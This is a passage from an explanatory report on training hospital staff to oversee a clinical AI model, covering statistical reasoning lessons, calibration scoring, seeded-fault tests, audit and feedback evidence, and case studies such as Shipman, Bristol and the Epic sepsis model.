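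The training also helped with kinds of problems that the worked examples didn't cover. The examples concerned things that people can measure objectively, such as athletic results, but they helped just as much with lotteries and matters of taste. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, using examples from the same kind of problem as the test again made no detectable difference. A hospital could therefore probably teach the principle with either gumballs or drafts. However, participants took the test immediately after the training, and Fong and colleagues warn that this probably helped them apply the training widely.

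On three of seven problems where sample size was not the issue, trained people were more likely to complain that the sample was too small (about 16% against 10%). In the hospital, an expert who made that mistake would dismiss 41 failures in 200 urgent messages as too few to judge, or ask for more of the drafts that nurses had rewritten heavily, even though the problem with that sample is how the hospital chose it.

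People often know the principle but don't notice that it applies. In another experiment, participants read about a businesswoman who is usually disappointed when she returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent. Only 5% of students without statistics training suggested that the first meal might have been lucky. When the story was about a businessman who chose dishes by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% did. Among technical staff at a research laboratory, most of whom had doctorates and had taken many statistics courses, 80% mentioned chance even without the pencil, although they surely differed from the students in other ways. A manager who praises a meeting because the following week was better faces the same problem. A note on the dashboard that the 500 drafts are a random sample might prompt managers to think of chance, as the pencil did for the students, though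 nobody seems to have tried it.

Physicians may start with an advantage. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate training in medicine and psychology had large effects on reasoning. But that training evidently leaves gaps, since the doctors who treated fictitious patients in the earlier experiments still rated a useless drug as effective.

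Teaching people to use base rates requires a different lesson. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials on working out how likely a condition is after a positive test. One taught people to put probabilities into a formula, and the other taught them to turn the probabilities into *natural frequencies*, or counts of cases. Both helped people solve new problems, but those who learned to use counts improved more at first and kept more of the improvement weeks later.

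Only 160 of the 650 drafts flagged by the hospital's grader model, or about 25%, are real failures. Someone who hears only that the grader "catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%" could easily guess three times that. The overseer should practise working out these counts herself, because presenting a problem differently may not be enough. Kaplan and Du tried to replicate this line of research in a statistics classroom and found that changing the format of a probability problem had no effect.

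### When instruction changes nothing

People can understand an idea without using it. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) tested whether people would judge a useless drug more accurately if they knew that chance alone had decided who received it. Each of the 260 participants in the first experiment saw 48 patients with headaches. Half the patients took the drug, and 18 of the 24 in each group recovered. For half of the participants, an animated coin toss decided each patient's treatment.

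Participants then rated the drug from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was 0. Those who saw the coin tosses gave it 54.5 on average, and the others gave it 52.5. In a second experiment with another 260 people, the researchers also explained why trials assign patients at random, and only let people continue if they could identify the reason in a multiple-choice question. People who received the explanation gave an average rating of 50.5, against 48.0 for those who did not. In both experiments, the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that the instruction had no effect.

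All the instructed participants in the second experiment had passed a quiz on the relevant idea, so a hospital that ends its AI course with a quiz may learn very little about how its overseers will behave. To find that out, the hospital has to watch them judge a system.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to help either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, offered people up to £2 for accurately rating a useless drug, on top of £1 for taking part. In two experiments with about 200 people each, the bonus had no detectable effect, whether participants heard about it before they treated the patients or just before they gave the rating.

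Instruction did help in the third experiment, which also had 200 participants. The researchers warned half of them about the usual error and told them to compare recovery with and without the drug. They also changed this group's goal from healing as many patients as possible to finding out whether the drug worked. The group rated the drug lower. The instruction accounted for 3.7% of the variation in ratings, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The benefit was clearest among people with a large budget for the drug, who otherwise gave it to most patients. Because the goal and the advice changed together, their effects can't be separated.

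The two sets of results are consistent if instruction works by changing what people look at. Vinas and colleagues' participants decided whom to treat. After the instruction they treated fewer patients, so they saw more of what happened without the drug, which seemed to explain their better ratings. Barreiro and colleagues' participants saw the same 48 patients whatever they had been told. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests teaching overseers a procedure. Before the physician concludes that the model handles wounds badly, she has to record its failure rate on messages that aren't about wounds. If she thinks a new instruction fixed the problem, she records what happened over the same weeks at a clinic that didn't use it.

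A specific rival explanation may also work better than a general warning. Barreiro and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people offered less money for a multivitamin after seeing evidence on its effects and learning that modern diets already provide enough vitamins. In the hospital, telling trainees that "most red wounds heal whatever the advice" is probably more useful than telling them to "beware of hidden causes".

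### Predicting the audit

The hospital's random sample gives overseers something that case review doesn't, which is a clear answer soon after they have committed themselves. It can turn each audit into practice:

1. Before anyone opens the month's grades, a colleague sets a range for one line of the intent statement, such as a missed-urgency rate between 15% and 25% of urgent messages.
2. The overseer writes down how likely she thinks it is that the audited rate will fall inside that range, and gives her reason in one line. Suppose she says 90%.
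3. The physicians grade the random sample without seeing her prediction.
4. The overseer sees the result next to her prediction, on the day the grading ends.
5. A program scores the prediction. If she was wrong, she reads some of the drafts behind the figure to find out what she had misunderstood.
6. After about 30 predictions, she compares her stated confidence with how often she was right.

A colleague sets the range because an overseer who chose her own could pick 0% to 100% and never be wrong. She predicts the audited rate because nobody will ever know the true one. The audited rate depends partly on which messages are sampled, and this limits how sure she should be. Even if she knew the true rate was exactly 20%, an audit of 200 urgent messages would give a rate between 15% and 25% only about 94% of the time.

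The score is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write each prediction as a probability p, and the result as o, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score for n predictions is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

A perfect score is zero. Suppose the overseer makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and six are right. Each correct prediction adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, so her average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If she had said 60% each time, each correct prediction would have added 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25, so her overconfidence gave her a worse score than expressing complete uncertainty would have.

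The 0.09 difference between 0.33 and 0.24 is the penalty for poor calibration. It equals the square of the gap between her 90% confidence and her 60% accuracy, and she can remove it by lowering her confidence to 60%. To score below 0.24, she has to know which of her predictions are more likely to be right. Suppose she gave 80% to five predictions, of which four were right, and 40% to the other five, of which two were right. She would still be right six times in ten, but her score would be 0.20.

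The Brier score also rewards honesty, because an expert who believes something is 60% likely gets the best expected score by saying 60%. A count of correct predictions would not distinguish her from a colleague who says 99% every time.

Ten predictions can reveal gross overconfidence but little else. An overseer whose 90% confidence is justified would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, but eight or fewer about 26% of the time. A hospital should therefore not correct her for getting eight right. At one prediction a month, she would need most of a year to make ten. She can predict several lines and clinics each month, but a single model update might make all those predictions wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number made in separate months.

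Her score should also beat a simple baseline, such as a program that predicts this month will be like the last six. If it doesn't, her predictions add no information beyond what the chart already shows.

The evidence for this loop comes from other fields. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that weather forecasters' probabilities of rain very closely matched how often it rained. These forecasters made many similar predictions and learned the answers within a day or so. In 1981, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that the physicians they studied did far worse at estimating whether patients with a cough had pneumonia. When the physicians put the chance at nearly 90%, only about one patient in five had pneumonia. Some of that gap may reflect caution, because missing pneumonia is worse than ordering a needless X-ray. But forecasters are good only at what they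 practise. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters predict hail less well than routine temperature and rain.

Training can improve calibration quickly. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people detailed feedback after each session of 200 judgements. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first session, but it carried over only partly to other kinds of judgement. Hospital overseers should therefore practise on audit results rather than trivia questions.

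The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence from realistic predictions. From 2011 to 2015, its volunteers forecast events such as elections and conflicts in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a training module on reasoning with probabilities, which included looking for comparable past cases. Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% relative to the control group in each of the four years.

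A gain of that size would lower a score of 0.24 to between 0.21 and 0.23. That is a small improvement for one prediction, but the training takes only an hour, and random assignment makes the result credible. The volunteers were unusually keen and kept forecasting for months, though, so a physician who takes the module once and never scores another prediction might gain less.

### Learning where a particular system fails

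An overseer can be good at reasoning about rates and still not know that this particular model overlooks a symptom in the last line of a prescription request, and the simplest way to teach her that is to tell her. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong gave people short descriptions of how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The study had 225 participants and three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate, partly because they caught more of the AI's errors and partly because they relied on it more where it performed well.

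In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag had crowd workers practise answering questions with an AI's help. The workers practised on carefully chosen examples and wrote their own guidelines for when to rely on the AI. Those who drew the right lessons did better afterwards. A hospital that teaches by example should therefore ask its overseers to state the rule they have learned, and correct it if it is wrong.

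*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) describes a later method that finds the lessons automatically. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then writes a rule describing how each group differs from similar cases outside it. People practise on examples from each group, get feedback, and then read the rule. This training raised accuracy by about five percentage points when people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, but it made no clear difference when they answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help.

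The hospital can build such lessons from the random sample it already has. If the physicians find that the model misses urgency in 45% of the messages where the symptom comes last, and in 12% of the others, they can describe this pattern in one line and collect 20 real drafts to practise on.

All three studies measured whether people relied on the AI correctly in individual cases, not whether they noticed a change in its failure rate. Knowing the old weak spots might even make a change harder to notice, if an overseer who has learned to look for symptoms in the last line pays less attention to everything else. Descriptions of weak spots also go out of date. Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make an AI more accurate but its users less accurate, because the new errors fall where the users had learned to trust it. After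 each update, the physicians need to check every description against new drafts before they teach it again.

General AI training is a weak substitute for knowing the system's faults. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. Half received sound advice throughout and scored about 85%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't make the physicians immune to bad advice.

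### Tests with seeded faults

A *seeded fault* is a known error that the hospital places among the outputs or data to see whether overseers find it. To test the physician, a colleague prepares 20 packs like those she practised on, using weeks she hasn't seen. Ten contain a week that the hospital has investigated and found sound, and the colleague plants one fault in each of the other ten. In some, he replaces sound drafts with real past failures until the missed-urgency rate doubles. In others, he puts all the extra failures into the Spanish messages, or cuts off the closing lines as a broken export would. The physician decides whether each week departs from the intent statement and says what she would check first.

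Suppose these are her results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten faulty weeks | 7 | 3 |
| Ten sound weeks | 2 | 8 |

Her sensitivity, d′, measures how well she can tell the two kinds of week apart, as it did for the reviewers who looked for biased pay decisions. The formula is

d′ = z(share of faulty weeks flagged) − z(share of sound weeks flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For 70%, z is 0.52, and for 20% it is −0.84, so d′ is 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.4. A person who flagged at random would score zero.

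A colleague who flags nine of the faulty weeks and five of the sound ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0, or about 1.3, so he is no better at telling the weeks apart and simply flags more readily. That may suit a hospital where a false alarm takes only an hour to check. The hospital can ask either of them to flag more or less often, but raising a low d′ requires more training or better information. If someone catches all ten faulty weeks, z is infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to each count and one to each total before they calculate the shares.

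Twenty packs give only a rough estimate of the physician's d′. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.6, or from nearly useless to excellent. With 80 packs and the same shares, it would run from about 0.8 to 2.0, but the test would take 16 hours at 12 minutes a pack. Using the test to judge the training is more realistic than using it to rank individuals.

If the hospital and its neighbours trained 12 overseers, left 12 others untrained for now, and gave each of them 20 packs, the comparison would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement of 0.7 in d′. The chance would be lower if the overseers' initial ability varied a lot. With an improvement of that size, the physician would catch nine faulty weeks instead of seven, while still wrongly flagging two sound ones. The comparison could easily miss a smaller improvement. Testing the same people before and after training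 would require different packs each time and an untrained group, because people get better at a test by taking it.

The hospital should also compare its overseers with the control chart. If the physicians grade 500 drafts a week, a program that flags every week with 13 or more failures will wrongly flag about 20% of ordinary weeks, as the physician did, but it will catch about 96% of weeks in which the failure rate has doubled. An overseer who has the same false alarm rate but catches only 70% of those weeks is less accurate than a simple count. Kahneman and Klein report that algorithms often outperform people when cues are weak, largely because algorithms are consistent. The hospital should therefore use the chart to flag changes in anything it already counts, and test overseers mainly on what the chart can't do, such as noticing a new kind of fault or recognising that a rise in failures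 comes from the grading.

Faults are also much rarer at work than in the test. If one week in 20 is faulty and the physician performs as she did on the packs, about 84% of her flags will be false alarms. She will probably also catch less than 70% of the faulty weeks, since the radiologists in the mammogram study missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

To measure this, the hospital can plant five old missed-urgency drafts in some of the weekly batches and record how many the readers catch. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The planted drafts must never reach a patient, and a program has to remove them before anyone calculates a rate. Readers should know that drafts are planted but not when. If the hospital punishes readers for misses, they will start to hunt for the planted drafts, and the results will no longer show how they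 normally read.

### A curriculum

The following programme takes 14 hours to begin with, plus about half an hour a month:

| Part | What the overseer does | Time | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and samples | Draws samples of 50 and 200 from a past month with a known failure rate, then explains five good or bad weeks | 1 hour | Borrowed: Fong and colleagues, everyday problems |
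| Base rates | Turns error rates into counts per 10,000 drafts | 2 hours | Borrowed: Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, probability problems |
| Comparisons | Writes down the comparison group before accepting any explanation | 1 hour | Borrowed: Vinas and colleagues, fictitious patients |
| Grading | Grades 50 drafts with settled grades and discusses every disagreement | 3 hours | None for this exercise |
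| This model's failures | Practises on real failures, states the rule, and gets corrected | 2 hours, again after each update | Tested on AI users, in single cases only: Cabrera, Mozannar and colleagues |
| Practice packs | Judges 5 past weeks and learns the answer after each | 1 hour | Borrowed: Hogarth and colleagues, simulated outcomes |
| Seeded-fault test | Judges 20 new packs without feedback until the end | 4 hours, twice a year | Borrowed measure, untested with AI overseers |
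| Scored predictions | Predicts about five audit results | Half an hour a month | Borrowed: weather forecasting and the Good Judgment Project |

Only the lessons on the model's own failures come from experiments in which people used AI, and those people judged single outputs. The rest of the training depends on the assumption that what works for gumballs, headaches and elections will work for drafts. This assumption is most plausible for the statistics lessons, because Fong's participants applied the principle to many kinds of problem. It is weakest for the practice packs, because a physician might need 5 of them or 500.

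If the hospital can afford only part of the programme, it should keep the lessons on this model's failures and the scored predictions. The lessons deal with faults that patients are encountering now, and the predictions cost little because the hospital needs the audit anyway. Dropping the test to keep all the lessons would be a mistake, because nobody would find out which of the borrowed methods worked.

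Audit and feedback shows professionals how their own practice compares with a standard or with their peers. It resembles the scored predictions, and hospitals have tried it on a much larger scale than anything in the table. Unlike the scored predictions, it doesn't require physicians to write down what they expect before they see the results. This difference may matter, because a physician who only receives a report on the month's failures can tell herself that she expected it, which she couldn't do if she had written "90%" beforehand.

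## What hospital programs show

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, killed more than 200 of his patients before his arrest in 1998, and many of the deaths looked natural. In January 1986, he visited an 81-year-old woman who had a bad chest. Relatives found her dead on her sofa, and a public inquiry concluded 16 years later that Shipman had killed her. She was the 65th of 260 people whom the inquiry counted as confirmed or probable victims (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). Old people with chest infections do die in winter, so a doctor looking at her case alone had little reason to suspect murder, but the number of such deaths among Shipman's patients should have raised suspicion.

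### Alarms from old death records

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues asked when routine statistics could have raised an alarm. They applied the sequential test to Shipman's older patients, to babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, and to adults treated by a team of heart surgeons in London.

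Deaths add points and survivals subtract them, as failed and sound drafts did in the hospital's version, but risk adjustment makes the points depend on how ill each patient was. If a patient's chance of dying is p, and the test looks for a doubling in the odds of death, then

death: + ln(2 / (1 + p))

survival: − ln(1 + p)

The death of a patient with a 5% risk of dying adds 0.64 points, and the death of one with a 50% risk adds 0.29. If the hospital accepts a 1% risk of each kind of error, the alarm sounds at 4.6 points. It would take eight deaths in a row among the low-risk patients to trigger it, or 16 among the high-risk ones. A surgeon therefore doesn't look dangerous just because they accept the sickest patients.

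The test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the 1991 national register of heart surgery appeared. For Shipman, it would have raised one in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and on which doctors Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared him with. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come after about 64 of the 260 deaths, while one in 1997 would have come only a year before his arrest. The test raised no alarm about the London surgeons. Spiegelhalter and colleagues chose the alarm limits knowing how the Bristol and Shipman cases ended, which makes detection look easier than it would have been at the time.

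Nobody could have run the test on Shipman in 1985, because nobody collected death rates for individual family doctors. A team at Imperial College London later assembled such figures for 1,009 doctors from 1993 onwards. Spiegelhalter and Best report that the rates varied more than 30-fold even after adjustment for patients' ages. Twelve doctors triggered an alarm, Shipman and the eleven with many deaths in nursing homes. At that alarm rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 320.

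The task became harder when patients began to register with practices instead of individual doctors. Researchers later simulated three years of monitoring at Scottish practices. The best of the three charts they tried reliably had a better than even chance of detecting a doctor only if that doctor killed ten patients a year. False alarms made up more than 15% of its signals or of the practices, depending on the set-up. Even when the chart worked, it would have detected the doctor only after about 30 murders. Checking each death certificate properly might stop such a doctor much sooner, so aggregate monitoring is a backup to single-case review here.

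The test may be more manageable where hospitals record risk well. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a trial run on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The test raised six alerts over 83 hospital-years, close to the five cases of unusually high mortality in the state's public reports.

Some doctors at Bristol did have figures. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, had collected preliminary data on deaths, and he discussed them with a professor in October 1991, according to the chronology in the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*. Minutes he took at an earlier meeting recorded a sense that outcomes had "been reaching crisis proportions", and someone told him not to take minutes again. The inquiry concluded that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical unit. A statistical alarm in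 1991 would have strengthened Bolsin's case, but someone with the power to stop the operations would still have had to act on it.

### What feedback does to ordinary practice

Most clinical patterns are less dramatic, and clinicians often don't know about their own. In *Facing Dementia in Primary Care*, many family doctors said they had been unaware of the gap between diagnosed and expected dementia cases in their practice until researchers sent them a report on the whole practice. The study wasn't designed to show whether they then diagnosed more people.

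Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the latest edition of a long-running systematic review, covers 292 randomised trials that tested whether such reports change what clinicians do. Its searches ran up to June 2020. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of the trials, and the most common subjects were prescribing and ordering tests.

In 177 of the trials, researchers compared audit and feedback with no feedback, using yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient received the recommended drug. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. At least a quarter of the outcomes didn't improve, and a quarter improved by 8.6 points or more. A weighted average that accounted for trial size was 6.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 8.2. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

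Feedback could help the invented hospital's nurses catch more of the model's errors. Even attentive nurses let 40 missed-urgency replies a month reach patients. That number would fall to about 35 if the share they correct rose by 2.7 percentage points, to about 28 if it rose by 6.2 points, and to 20 if the model made half as many errors. Feedback is worth having, but on these numbers, the hospital should put more effort into correcting the model.

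Feedback had larger effects in trials with the following features:

- The report covered the recipient's own practice instead of the team's.
- It compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average of all peers had no clear benefit.
- It came with support from a respected local colleague whom the recipient already knew.
- The delivery was interactive, for instance with a discussion as well as a written report.
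- Recipients had help using the results and a specific plan for improvement.

Most of this list comes from comparing different trials, and trials that used an action plan may have differed in other ways too. Experiments that directly compared two kinds of feedback support only two items, comparison with peers and designs that help people find and act on the most important problems. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. One guess is that researchers repeat feedback when a habit is hard to change.

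The gains from feedback were also larger where clinicians had performed poorly to begin with and where hospitals added other measures such as reminders or teaching. Feedback also seems to help get clinicians to stop providing care of little value, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six trials and found an odds ratio of 0.82 for such care. If 30% of patients had been receiving it, that would reduce the share to about 26%. However, the expected effect in a new setting ranged from a large reduction to an increase.

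In the pilot of a British asthma trial, *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care*, most of the staff interviewed had not studied their feedback reports. One doctor said that doing so was on the to-do list. Technical changes had also delayed nearly all the monthly reports. Those who had read them found them useful, and staff suggested training in how to use them. The hospital should probably spend ten minutes going through the figures with each nurse instead of emailing a dashboard link.

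### Breast-screening audits

Radiologists who read screening mammograms have worked with routine audits for decades. US federal rules require every mammography facility to follow up the mammograms it reported as suspicious and compare them with the pathology results. At least once a year, a designated physician must review the figures and give each radiologist their own results and the facility's. Since September 2024, the audit has had to include at least the recall rate (the percentage of women the radiologist calls back for more tests), the cancer detection rate, and the share of positive readings that turn out to be cancer.

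Measuring a radiologist's cancer detection rate takes far more data than measuring her recall rate. US radiologists must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified. A radiologist who reads that many and recalls 10% of the women has a recall rate accurate to within about two percentage points. But if she detects five cancers per 1,000 women, she will find about five in those two years, and could easily find one or nine by chance. The facility can quickly tell whether she recalls too many women, but it needs years of data to tell whether she finds too few cancers.

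The audit also starts from suspicious mammograms, so it can miss a cancer that a radiologist called normal. The facility learns about that patient only if it hears from her or her doctors, or checks its records against a cancer registry. Britain's screening service tracks *interval cancers*, which appear between a woman's normal result and her next screening, and has readers recheck the old images. The hospital with the drafting model could similarly find some of the failures its nurses never hear about by checking emergency admissions for patients whose messages had received a relaxed reply in the previous week.

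Long experience with audits hasn't brought every radiologist within the recommended limits. In *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (2017), Constance Lehman and colleagues analysed about 1.7 million examinations in the United States. Most radiologists exceeded the recommended minimum cancer detection rate, but almost half recalled more women than the guidelines advise. A survey of practice can't show whether the rates would have been worse without audits.

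In 1992, Michael Linver and colleagues reported a clearer improvement after radiologists in one community practice attended courses on reading mammograms. The practice measured the change by auditing 38,633 cases. This is good evidence that an audit can show whether training worked, but not that the audit made the radiologists better.

### A sepsis alarm that hospitals trusted too early

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics quickly. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that continually scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before independent researchers published a thorough evaluation of it.

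Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues made that check at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They went back through 38,455 hospital stays and recorded whether the score had reached the alert threshold of 6:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
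| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also added little to what clinicians already knew. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) triggered an alert and did not receive timely antibiotics.

Epic had reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. One mistaken alert would have given a doctor no reason to suspect a gap that large, because even a good alarm is often wrong when the condition is uncommon.

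*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the sepsis model among several cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which it is unclear who is responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system, or nobody does so in practice. Michigan did have a committee responsible for clinical AI, and it switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020. The first wave of COVID-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital, and the model was raising too many spurious alerts. Wong and other researchers later counted alerts at 24 US hospitals over the same period. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. A weekly count of alerts per patient would have shown this at any of the hospitals.

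Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. That answers part of the criticism, but each hospital then has its own version and needs its own measurements.

Later work on the original model also revealed a flaw in the usual way of measuring such tools. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, examined 77,582 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.62 for scores it gave before a patient met the formal definition of sepsis, but it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the analysis included only scores from before clinicians had started to test or treat the patient for sepsis. The model seemed to be picking up the doctors' suspicions. People monitoring an early-warning tool should therefore check that its warnings came before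 staff suspected the condition.

Agyei also examines an algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients when choosing who would get extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how much care they needed. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as needing less help. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so a dashboard comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed the bias. Researchers found it only when they compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

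### What reviews find after launch

Monitoring helps patients only if it detects a real fault and someone then makes a change that works. Most published work on clinical AI does not show that this happens. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found one guideline, which gave only limited advice on what to measure and how to analyse it.

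Two reviews from 2026 describe a similar gap. One of them, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), covered 25 earlier reviews. The earlier reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but methods, thresholds for action and responses to a fault were poorly standardised. Several of them may have drawn on the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent reviews would be.

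The other review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), looked at primary research. It found only 18 eligible studies or reports, and only some of those concerned monitoring of a system in live use. The evidence from live use came mostly from radiology and from rich countries. Monitoring was more useful where it was connected to a way of correcting the system and to people responsible for doing so. Hospitals also learned from signals other than accuracy, such as user complaints and extra work for staff. The review left out internal reports and vendors' documents, so it would have missed hospitals that monitor their systems without publishing the results.

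In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reported that a review of 12 studies found none with a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. The article doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't check how it chose the studies or defined a "formal mechanism". Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when software goes live, but that doesn't follow even if the count is correct, because a paper about developing a model may not describe what the hospital did later. If the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none would also be compatible with up to 22% of such projects having a mechanism.

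There is little evidence about how AI medical devices affect patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital that monitors a device that has not been evaluated this way can find out whether it still performs as it did at first, but not whether it was helping patients to begin with.

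### Registries and hospital units

The American College of Radiology, the professional body for US radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI for AI tools that read medical images. Participating departments submit the tools' results, information from the radiologists' reports and details of the examinations. A department can then see how often a tool agrees with its radiologists, whether the rate of agreement changes over time or between scanners, and how its figures compare with those from other sites. This gives a small hospital a comparison it could not make alone, much as the national register did for Bristol.

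Agreement has the same weakness as the override rate, however, because the radiologist may have seen the AI's result first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and the AI misses ten of those and wrongly flags 60 others. If the radiologists correct every error, they agree with the AI on 93% of the scans. If they accept the AI's result on five of the missed bleeds, agreement rises to 93.5%, but five patients have a wrong report. Departments can avoid this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's result.

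Some hospitals have set up their own units. Duke University's health system has had a committee for clinical algorithms since 2021. The committee keeps a register of these algorithms, reviews each one at fixed stages before it enters general use, and expects the responsible team to keep checking its performance. A register is a modest but useful start, since a hospital can't monitor a tool it doesn't know its clinics are using.

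Michigan's decision to switch off the sepsis alerts may still be the strongest example of such a unit affecting care. It spared staff many false alarms, but there was no comparison group to show whether patients did better. Much of the evidence for registries and units likewise shows that hospitals can collect the figures and sometimes act on them, but the benefit to patients remains a reasonable inference.

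### The Penda Health trial

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Its AI Consult tool, built on one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, reads the notes as a clinician types them and warns of possible mistakes in diagnosis or treatment. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credited the tool and said she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect.

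Penda and OpenAI first compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool in 2025. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. To get this result, Penda also tracked how often clinicians finished a visit with a serious, or "red", warning outstanding, and used the figures to coach them, with help from colleagues who championed the tool. The share of visits that ended this way fell from more than a third to about a fifth, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison group, where the tool recorded warnings without showing them.

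This looks much like the feedback that worked best in the Cochrane review, with individual figures, a local champion and something specific to do. But the coaching came with other encouragement, so nobody can tell how much the figures contributed. The measure also came from the tool, and a clinician could clear a warning either by treating the patient differently or just by writing a fuller note, so the physicians' separate ratings matter more.

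A randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, then tested whether patients got better. It ran from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans in the AI group. Experts also judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate, and nobody linked a serious adverse event to the tool.

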